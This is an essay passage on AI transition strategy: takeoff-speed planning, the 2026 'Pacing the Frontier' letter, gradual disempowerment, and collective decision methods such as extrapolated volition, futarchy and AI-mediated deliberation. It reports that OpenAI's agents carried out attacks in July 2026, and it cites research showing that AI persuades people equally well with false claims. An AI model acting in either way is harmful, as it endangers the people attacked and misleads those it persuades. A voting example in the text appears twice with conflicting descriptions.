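| Assumptions | Transition | Probability | Benefit per unit of effort | Expected benefit |
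|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Sudden | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| First case | Gradual | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second case | Sudden | 60% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Second case | Gradual | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |

In the first case, effort spent on a gradual transition does 25 times as much good as effort spent on a sudden one. Changing the probabilities alone would rarely reverse this result. With a benefit per unit of effort of 0.2 for a sudden transition and 3 for a gradual one, the sudden transition would have to be more than 15 times as likely to deserve more effort. The second case reverses the ranking because a sudden transition is more likely and early work on it does more good than in the first case. A gradual transition still has the higher benefit per unit of effort, but not by enough to make up for its lower probability.

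The main question is therefore how much early work could help in a sudden transition. Vinge's comparison with an earthquake suggests that it could help very little, but engineers prepare for earthquakes they can't predict by making buildings stronger. Likewise, if the goals of the first superintelligence determine what happens next, work on those goals may be valuable however fast the transition is. It also has to be finished beforehand, because nobody will have time to do it later.

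In a gradual transition, however, people can do some of the work later, when they know more. Suppose others would eventually do 80% of what a planner does today. The planner's contribution is then 0.6 per unit instead of 3, and the expected benefit in the first case falls from 1.5 to 0.3. This is still five times the figure for a sudden transition, but the advantage is much smaller. The advantage would be larger for decisions that cannot wait, such as agreements that countries will sign only while none of them knows who will be ahead.

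The benefit of a unit of effort also falls as more people work on a problem. If the first unit spent on a gradual transition is worth 1.5, the second 1/2 of that, the third 1/3, and so on, the 25th is worth 0.06. At that point a planner should start putting some effort into the sudden case. The leverage argument therefore supports preparing for a gradual transition first, but it doesn't justify ignoring a sudden one.

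This kind of argument is easy to misuse. Planners may choose to prepare for the future in which their skills are useful and, after years of working on it, come to believe that it is also the most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this criticism when they write that, because they reject a fast takeoff, they needn't look further ahead than their scenario. If they are wrong about the takeoff, they have no second plan. People who expect a sudden transition can make the same mistake, especially if they specialise in designing the goals of AI systems.

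The best defence is to keep considering futures that don't fit the plan. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) advised his audience to think about many scenarios, including ones "at the extremes of what you can bring yourself to believe". He enjoyed imagining futures without a singularity even though he thought one was likely. Planners who write down what a sudden transition would look like and what would make it more likely can at least notice when the numbers in the table need to change.

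### Preparing for several futures

In his USENIX talk, Vinge advised planners to work out several credible scenarios and list the symptoms that would show each one beginning. He told them not to believe any single grand projection or any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated. Planners who see the symptoms early enough may be able to take advantage of the change or even prevent it. Vinge admitted that the method would not cover every surprise.

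In "The Machines Stop", one of his scenarios for that talk, computing collapses everywhere. He worried that almost every modern device depends on semiconductors, which makes them a single point of failure. He suggested, among other things, encouraging hobbyists who build equipment without semiconductors. He thought they wouldn't save many lives but might save civilisation.

In 2007 Vinge applied the method to futures without a singularity. He imagined that programmers would never learn to make good use of ever more powerful hardware, and called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams". The early symptoms would be enormous software projects that fail so badly their owners abandon them, followed by falling demand for faster chips and then slower progress in making them. These symptoms make the scenario testable. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were complaining that progress was too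 fast, roughly the opposite of what the scenario implies.

He then described three ways in which history might continue over tens of thousands of years. In "A Return to MADness", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress leads to a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. According to Long Now's summary of the talk, Vinge found the last of these the most probable.

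Vinge's main worry was that humanity has only one history to learn from. We can't compare thousands of civilisations to learn which risks are deadly, as a doctor can compare patients to learn which habits are dangerous. He therefore recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would make the species harder to destroy and eventually provide other histories to learn from. As a first step, he wanted the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000, to fall at least tenfold. Governments could encourage this by promising to buy launches from any company that met a target price. He also wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care what happens then.

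He thought that space settlements would probably matter in a future with a singularity too. That makes them a possible example of a *robust measure*, a preparation that helps across many different futures. Suppose a robust measure has a benefit of 0.1 in a sudden transition, 1 in a gradual one and 2 if superintelligence never arrives. With the probabilities from the first case, its expected benefit is

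0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.93.

This is less than the 1.5 for work aimed only at a gradual transition. But suppose the planner is wrong, and the chance of a gradual transition is really 20% and the chance of no superintelligence is 50%. The specialised work is then worth only 0.6, while the robust measure is worth 1.23. Robust measures are most attractive to planners who don't trust their own probabilities, and probably no planner should trust theirs on this subject.

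Narayanan and Kapoor prefer robust measures for much the same reason. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better off whether the cause is an AI, a hacker or a flood. Promoting diffusion means getting people to adopt AI more widely, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits on how fast this can happen to give society time to adapt.

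Narayanan and Kapoor give more detail in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, defenders paid people to report security flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired faults faster. They mostly didn't restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar work to protect schools, hospitals and power grids, with experts using AI to look for weaknesses before attackers do. Against biological weapons, they recommend better checks on orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. These measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

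They concede that the early years of internet attacks were painful, and that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the US government does badly. It is easier for a president to restrict a few companies than to improve security in thousands of hospitals.

*Staged release* can gain time for this work. A developer gives a new AI system to a small group first, watches what happens and then widens access. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full version in November. If defenders are in the first group, they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think testing systems before release could help defenders in this way, but that restricting access would give them at most a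 few extra months. After that, somebody publishes an *open-weight* model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run. A few months is enough for repairs that take weeks, but nearly useless if hospitals need years to replace their old equipment.

Staged release also doesn't help when a system causes trouble before its release, as OpenAI's agents did. It may even make change more sudden for the public. If a company improves a system in private for two years before releasing it, only the company experiences the change gradually.

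### Slowing the frontier

Vinge wanted a soft takeoff but thought that banning research would be futile. In a September 2005 talk, he suggested making people faster instead, through *intelligence amplification*, the use of computers to improve human thinking. Researchers might then keep up with events as a runaway approached. The transition might not take any longer, but people would have some chance of controlling it. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry the results of millions of years of violent evolution, while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted that this was a real danger and proposed doing as much of the research as possible in public and letting as many people as possible benefit from it, since humanity as a whole is already wiser than any of its members. By 2012 he thought there was a good chance that people working together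 over the internet would be the first greater-than-human intelligence, and could then guide the others.

On 28 July 2026, many of the people building AI published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the most capable AI systems. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), gives the full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories expected AI companies to automate AI research soon, which might make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wanted these tools in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) also reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

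OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. One count that Mowshowitz quotes put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, so the letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of employees' views in general. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either that AI systems sometimes hack other companies or that they might destroy humanity, and that readers and signatories would probably understand it differently. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different fears make the same request.

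In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow how fast they improve AI models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out the July attacks. He did not want to stop development, but he thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make progress on alignment.

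He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, to check whether the companies followed their own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with help from governments where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

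The last two steps are necessary because a company can't gain much time by slowing down on its own. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival and halves its speed while the rival keeps its pace. The rival catches up after 12 months, at a level the leader would otherwise have reached six months earlier. Slowing down more sharply makes the rival catch up sooner. In this simple model, a leader can't delay the frontier by more than its original lead, so Amodei's year or two would require either a very large lead or an agreement. The model would be too pessimistic if rivals mostly copy the leader, because they would then slow down too.

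Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He had already said after the July attacks that society might need time to "harden" against new AI abilities, Axios reports. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. But he added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. This form of staged release would leave the pace of research unchanged. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were both seeking large investments to build more capable systems.

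President Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. China had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from it so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

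Trump's reply is what you would expect from someone who sees the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if they cooperated. The first number in each pair is what company A gets each month, and the second is what B gets.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

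Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3. Outside evaluators could change this by making cheating visible. If A secretly races and B finds out after a month, A gains one point. But B will then race too, and A will get one point less in every later month than if neither had raced. So cheating leaves A worse off if B finds out quickly and the game goes on for long enough.

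The game might not go on, however. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes the view that the first country or company to automate AI research would keep extending its lead until nobody could resist it. A cheat who got that far would never face retaliation. But some signatories of the July letter think nobody would win such a race, because nobody would control the resulting AI. If so, the 4 in the table should be replaced by a very low number, and even a selfish player who understood this would want to slow down. The players' beliefs about whether the winner could control its AI may therefore matter more than how much they trust one another.

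Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended these races by making companies bear the costs. This is encouraging for races within one country. No regulator has similar power over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them would depend on inspections and on each side's interest in keeping it.

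In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for AI laws and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed. In December, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, explained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei meant the principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz mainly criticized Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while showing other companies that responsible development is possible. Other companies may copy the good example, but the competition also gives them a reason to go faster.

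### Losing control slowly

Even a successful slowdown might not leave people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes this danger. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill more and more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. This could happen without any machine rebelling, and each replacement may be legal, profitable and even popular.

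Amadori and colleagues describe a similar route to losing control, in which organisations hand decisions to AI systems because they fear falling behind less hesitant competitors. The systems become part of so much infrastructure that nobody dares to switch them off. If institutions handed over 5% of the important decisions that people still make each year, humans would have lost about half of these decisions after 14 years and 92% after 50.

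This is a serious problem for the leverage argument, which assumes that people in a gradual transition can use the time they have. In the earlier example, a unit of effort was worth 3 in the gradual case, but it could be worth much less if people lose the power to correct mistakes long before the transition ends. Most of the value would then come from work in the early years. A slow process might also be harder to resist than a sudden one, because there may never be a day when the danger is obvious to everyone.

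Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, in the same way that much factory work now consists of supervising machines. They argue that companies will want this because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also list many ways to keep control without approving every action, such as regular audits, automatic shutdowns, and systems that let people reverse what an AI has done.

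Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about profit works well for unreliable AI, but the disempowerment scenario is mostly about AI that does its job well. A bank doesn't lose money by dismissing its last human loan officer if the AI makes better loans. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a human who must approve everything tends to approve without checking or to lose out to a less safe competitor. Their other methods are more promising, but a company may not want to use them if the only thing at stake is the public's influence.

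Slow change at least lets people look for symptoms, as Vinge recommended. A country could track how much of its tax revenue comes from wages, how often officials overrule the advice of AI systems, and whether its power grid could run for a week without them. It would also need to decide in advance who must act when these figures get worse, because people who notice the problem later may no longer have the authority to act.

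## Choosing how to decide instead of what to aim for

A country can decide in advance who must act when people start losing control of AI, without knowing what the emergency will look like. Several writers would approach the whole transition this way. They doubt that people today can describe a good outcome, or would agree on one if they could, but they think people may still agree on a fair and correctable way to choose one.

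Two children who both want the larger piece of a cake can agree that one will cut it and the other will choose. They can agree without knowing where the cut will fall, because the rule gives the child with the knife a reason to cut evenly. Constitutions work partly the same way. The US Constitution, written in 1787, doesn't mention air travel, but it establishes who makes laws about such things and how later generations can amend it.

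A *decision process* is a rule or institution that turns people's wishes and beliefs into a choice, such as a vote, a deliberating assembly or a market. Before trusting one with decisions after a singularity, people would want it to take account of what everyone wants, including those with little power. It should also use what anyone knows about consequences, because people can want cheap energy without knowing whether a reactor is safe. It should let people correct mistakes, and it should resist capture by whoever would gain most from controlling it. These demands can conflict. For example, letting a majority change the rules quickly makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets a demagogue with a brief majority rewrite the rules.

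### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal is to have a superintelligence work out what people want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls *volition*, even though he decides to take box A.

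He proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would start with a model of each person's mind and predict how their wishes would change if they learned more, thought for longer, lost the traits they want to lose and spent longer growing up together. It would then look for wishes that most of these improved people share.

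Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust the result.

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how much the wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, and at long distance they would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

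In measuring agreement, the AI might give more weight to a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity than to a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely and visibly instead of guessing.

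He intended all this only as a starting point. The AI would first find out what people want in its place, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different superintelligence. It would shut itself down if people, on reflection, wouldn't want it to run. This is also why he rejected the simpler plan of granting each person's extrapolated wish. A collective process can decide to give everyone separate control, but separate individuals couldn't redesign the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his own rules about agreement might have the same problem, because they could be too hard for people to replace.

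In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general approach *indirect normativity*. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Indirect normativity*, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. *Superintelligence 14*, another part of the online reading guide to the book, notes that this means giving the hard intellectual work to the AI. This differs from the argument for leaving everything to wiser minds because the AI's task is to find out what humans would want, and its own opinion about what is good doesn't count.

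Yudkowsky argued that this is fair by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were honestly afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side would take advice to adopt the other's values, but each could urge the other not to trust its present beliefs, to work out what a wiser version of itself would think, and to include everyone in the world. The argument only works on people who admit that they might be badly mistaken. It also leaves a lot of power with the programmers, who choose how to define a wiser version of someone. Yudkowsky conceded this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

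The proposal also depends on engineers being able to make a superintelligence pursue any goal they choose, which Yudkowsky considered the harder problem. People's wishes might also diverge as they learned more. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different possible future versions of Fred would probably write different AIs, so there may be no single answer to what Fred would want.

The result would also be hard to check. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge might therefore veto an improvement because it was shocking, but without a judge nobody would catch a malfunction. A person today might be unable to tell an incomprehensible improvement from an incomprehensible mistake.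 The incomprehensibility claim is therefore a problem for this process too, but only at the final check.

### Ten thousand years of discussion

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would leave the thinking to people and give them much more time. In a *long reflection*, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book, this reflection is the second stage of his strategy for humanity, after reaching safety. Proposed lengths range from "centuries (or more)", Ord's phrase, to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

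*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill explained how such a reflection might work. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero and build a society that keeps as many options open as possible. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what matters. AI systems could supply arguments and create new experiences to help people judge, but humans would make the judgements themselves or hand them over only gradually. MacAskill thought it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it.

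He compared the delay to the time someone spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, spending 10,000 of them on the decision is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life. He hoped that well-informed people with so much time would converge on an answer. If they didn't, they could compromise, for example by devoting different parts of the universe to different ideals.

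Keeping the discussion going would be much harder than justifying its length. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a war, a coup or a mistake ends it. The chance that it lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that it lasts a thousand years is about 0.004%. For a 50% chance of reaching 10,000 years, the annual risk would have to be below roughly 1 in 14,000, a level of stability that no human government has come close to.

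Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argued that a society stable enough to carry out a long reflection would itself be dangerous. In ordinary times, many small changes add up within a few decades to something extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in far more of life than it would to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

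A defender could reply that people would only have to avoid changes that can never be undone, but it is hard to say which changes those are, because almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough resources. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people may also have to make irreversible choices to reach safety. If they need a global police force to stop anyone building biological weapons, for example, they must decide who controls it before they have reflected on how the world should be governed.

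Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA quotes at length, is especially concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale, and he objected to the general strategy of relying on wiser descendants. He pointed out that if careful and compassionate people control the future, they will already have averted most of the worst outcomes. Those outcomes are more likely if events pass a point of no return by accident and such people never get control. Work that only improves a good process of reflection therefore helps least in the most dangerous scenarios.

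In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill moved to a more flexible idea than the long reflection. A *viatopia* is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is only one version of it. He compares people to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to where they can see. MacAskill lists things that would help a society whatever its aim, such as scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants the society to keep its options open and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time.

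The list is a counterpart, for societies, of the convergent sub-goals Bostrom expects almost any superintelligence to have. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with designing an ideal society, which has a bad record, and with what Popper called piecemeal engineering, in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the piecemeal approach fails when many huge problems arrive together and people have to choose among them. His own list doesn't settle such choices either. It includes both faster science and a lower risk of catastrophe, and people who disagree about slowing AI development disagree about which to put first. *Why viatopia is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one of MacAskill's more practical suggestions, a global constitutional convention that its members could repeatedly extend as they discovered more to consider.

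### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Hanson's own proposal, in *Futarchy*, requires neither a superintelligence nor a thousand years of peace, so it could in principle start tomorrow. He complains that governments often adopt policies that hurt nearly everyone, even though somebody knew beforehand that they would. He wants elected representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which might combine income with health, leisure, equality and the state of the environment. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A policy would become law whenever market prices clearly implied that it would raise expected welfare.

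Suppose the welfare score runs from 0 to 100 and a contract pays £1 per point in ten years' time. Traders buy and sell the contract in two markets, one for trades that count only if the government adopts the policy and the other for trades that count only if it doesn't. Once the government has decided, it cancels the trades that don't count and returns the money. If the price is £62 in the first market and £58 in the second, traders expect the policy to add four points, and it passes. Someone who thinks the score would be 55 with the policy can sell contracts at £62, expecting to gain £7 on each if the policy passes. These sales push the price down, so the trader's knowledge affects the decision.

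Hanson offers some evidence that such prices are accurate. Racetrack odds improve on racing experts' forecasts, betting markets have beaten opinion polls at predicting American elections, and a market inside Hewlett-Packard consistently beat the company's official forecasts of its printer sales. These questions all had clear answers fairly soon. Hanson calls futarchy "as yet untried", and he works through 33 design issues in the full academic version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013).

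An obvious problem is capture, because whoever controls the welfare measure decides who wins the bets. Hanson would have several agencies measure welfare, with enough overlap and independence to deter most corruption. The economist Tyler Cowen has doubted that values and beliefs can be separated easily. Voters who include leisure in the measure, for example, may do so because they believe it makes people happy, a factual belief that no market has tested.

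The system has a worse problem with extinction. Suppose a policy would raise the score to 80 if people survive but has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whereas rejecting it would leave the score at 75 with no such risk. If extinction counts as zero, the policy's expected score is 72, so people should reject it. But a trader who foresees the danger can't profit from it, because money won or saved is useless if everyone dies. The contract would therefore trade at close to £80, and the policy would pass. Legislators could add early warnings to the measure, such as the number of serious AI accidents in the next two years, but they would have to know beforehand which accidents to count.

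Even without extinction, the measure might stop making sense. If minds merge and divide as Vinge imagined, nobody can calculate income per person without deciding what a person is. The representatives could redefine the measure, but traders setting prices today would have to guess the new definition.

### Three voters and no winner

Futarchy leaves the choice of goals to ordinary politics, and voting has a problem that better information can't fix. Suppose three people are choosing between building superintelligence now in a national project (A), building it later under an international body (B) and never building it (C).

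| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | A | B | C |
| **Voter 2** | B | C | A |
| **Voter 3** | C | A | B |

Suppose three voters must choose between developing a technology without world control (A), developing it under world control (B), and not developing it (C). Voter 1 wants the technology as soon as possible. Voter 2 wants it only if the world controls it. Voter 3 would prefer to do without it but is most afraid of a world government. All three views are reasonable, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

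In practice, somebody would break the cycle by setting the order of the votes. If the group votes on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can decide the future of superintelligence without voting.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule fully avoids this kind of problem. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and he required them to have three properties that seem modest.

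1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
3. No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

*Arrow's theorem* is that no rule has all three. A points system shows how the second one can fail. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, A, B and C tie with three points each. If C then drops out, A beats B by two votes to one, so the group's ranking of A and B changes even though no voter's preference between them has.

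Voting can still be useful. Cycles can't arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as pausing development for 0, 5 or 20 years, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Arrow's proof also applies only to voting rules that use rankings alone. A rule that uses how strongly people want each option, as Yudkowsky's proposal does, may do better, but it gives voters a reason to exaggerate. An AI that could read voters' minds wouldn't need to rely on what they reported, but many people would reject a system that involved mind-reading.

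### Trials with real people

A vote counts the preferences people already have, but in a discussion they can change their minds or find a compromise that wasn't on the ballot. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for such discussions. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by reasoning together.

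Tessler and colleagues trained a system to write statements that get the highest possible approval from a group. Each member first writes an opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second predicts how much each member would like each draft. The group sees the most promising statement and criticises it, and the system writes a revised version.

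The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators about 56% of the time, a real but small preference. Tessler and colleagues report that participants also found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the AI had mediated, whereas people who only read one another's opinions did not come closer together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later account of the work, presents the method's main attraction as its fairness, speed and ease of use with large numbers of people. The AI did in seconds what took human mediators several minutes. It gave majority and minority opinions their proper weight at first, but gave minority opinions too much after the round of criticism.

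Some critics doubt that approval is the right target. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think people should hold discussions to reach consensus. A group can agree on a statement because it is vague, so an AI designed to win approval may write vague statements. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic discussion depends. People who have argued face to face may accept a decision they dislike because they saw that others took them seriously, and a well-written statement might not have the same effect.

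Participation is another problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research suggesting that some groups are much less willing to take part in a discussion if an AI mediates it. If they stay away, the process won't include their wishes. Even willing participants have to read, write and come back for later rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Each representative has to guess what its owner would say, which is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Unlike his superintelligence, the representative would work on questions where the owner can still read the result and object.

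AI companies have also asked the public how their products should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. About half of its ideas matched Anthropic's own rules, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules and performed about as well at language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to difficult requests, then checked their preferences against its own guidelines. It found that the preferences and guidelines mostly agreed, and it adopted some, but not all, of the changes the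 preferences suggested.

These trials show that ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about capture, because in both cases a company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Neither company asked whether it should build more capable systems.

When pollsters ask, most Americans are cautious. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. In the same month the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement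 is a proposal about how to decide, since it sets conditions for going ahead but leaves open whether superintelligence should eventually exist.

An organisation with a cause may word its poll questions to favour that cause, and the 64% includes people who would disagree with each other as soon as somebody claimed to have shown that a system was safe. Most respondents had probably never thought about what such a demonstration would involve so, as with Fred, their stated wishes may differ from the ones they would have if they knew more. One remedy is a citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public hears evidence and argues for several days before voting. But the organisers can still influence the result through their choice of evidence, much as a pollster can through the wording of questions.

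### Wishes that AI has shaped

If AI systems can change what people want, anyone who controls those systems can influence a decision without tampering with votes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI systems are. In their first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table compares the changes in their ratings with the changes after people chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

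| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. In a fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity.

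The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual, though another study found that tailoring helped considerably.

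Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is a problem for any process that relies on better arguments winning over time, as MacAskill's viatopia does.

A rough calculation suggests that AI persuasion could change the result of a close vote. Suppose 45% of voters support a proposal and 55% oppose it, and an AI talks to a fifth of the opponents just before the vote. In the experiments, 48% of the people who started out opposed to the AI's position ended up supporting it. At that rate, about 5% of the electorate would change sides, and the proposal would pass with just over 50%. But when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the average change in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the voters who changed sides went back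 in the same proportion, support would fall to less than 46%.

The vote would also be harder to swing than this suggests. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and most voters wouldn't spend 15 minutes typing messages to a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might keep an opinion from fading.

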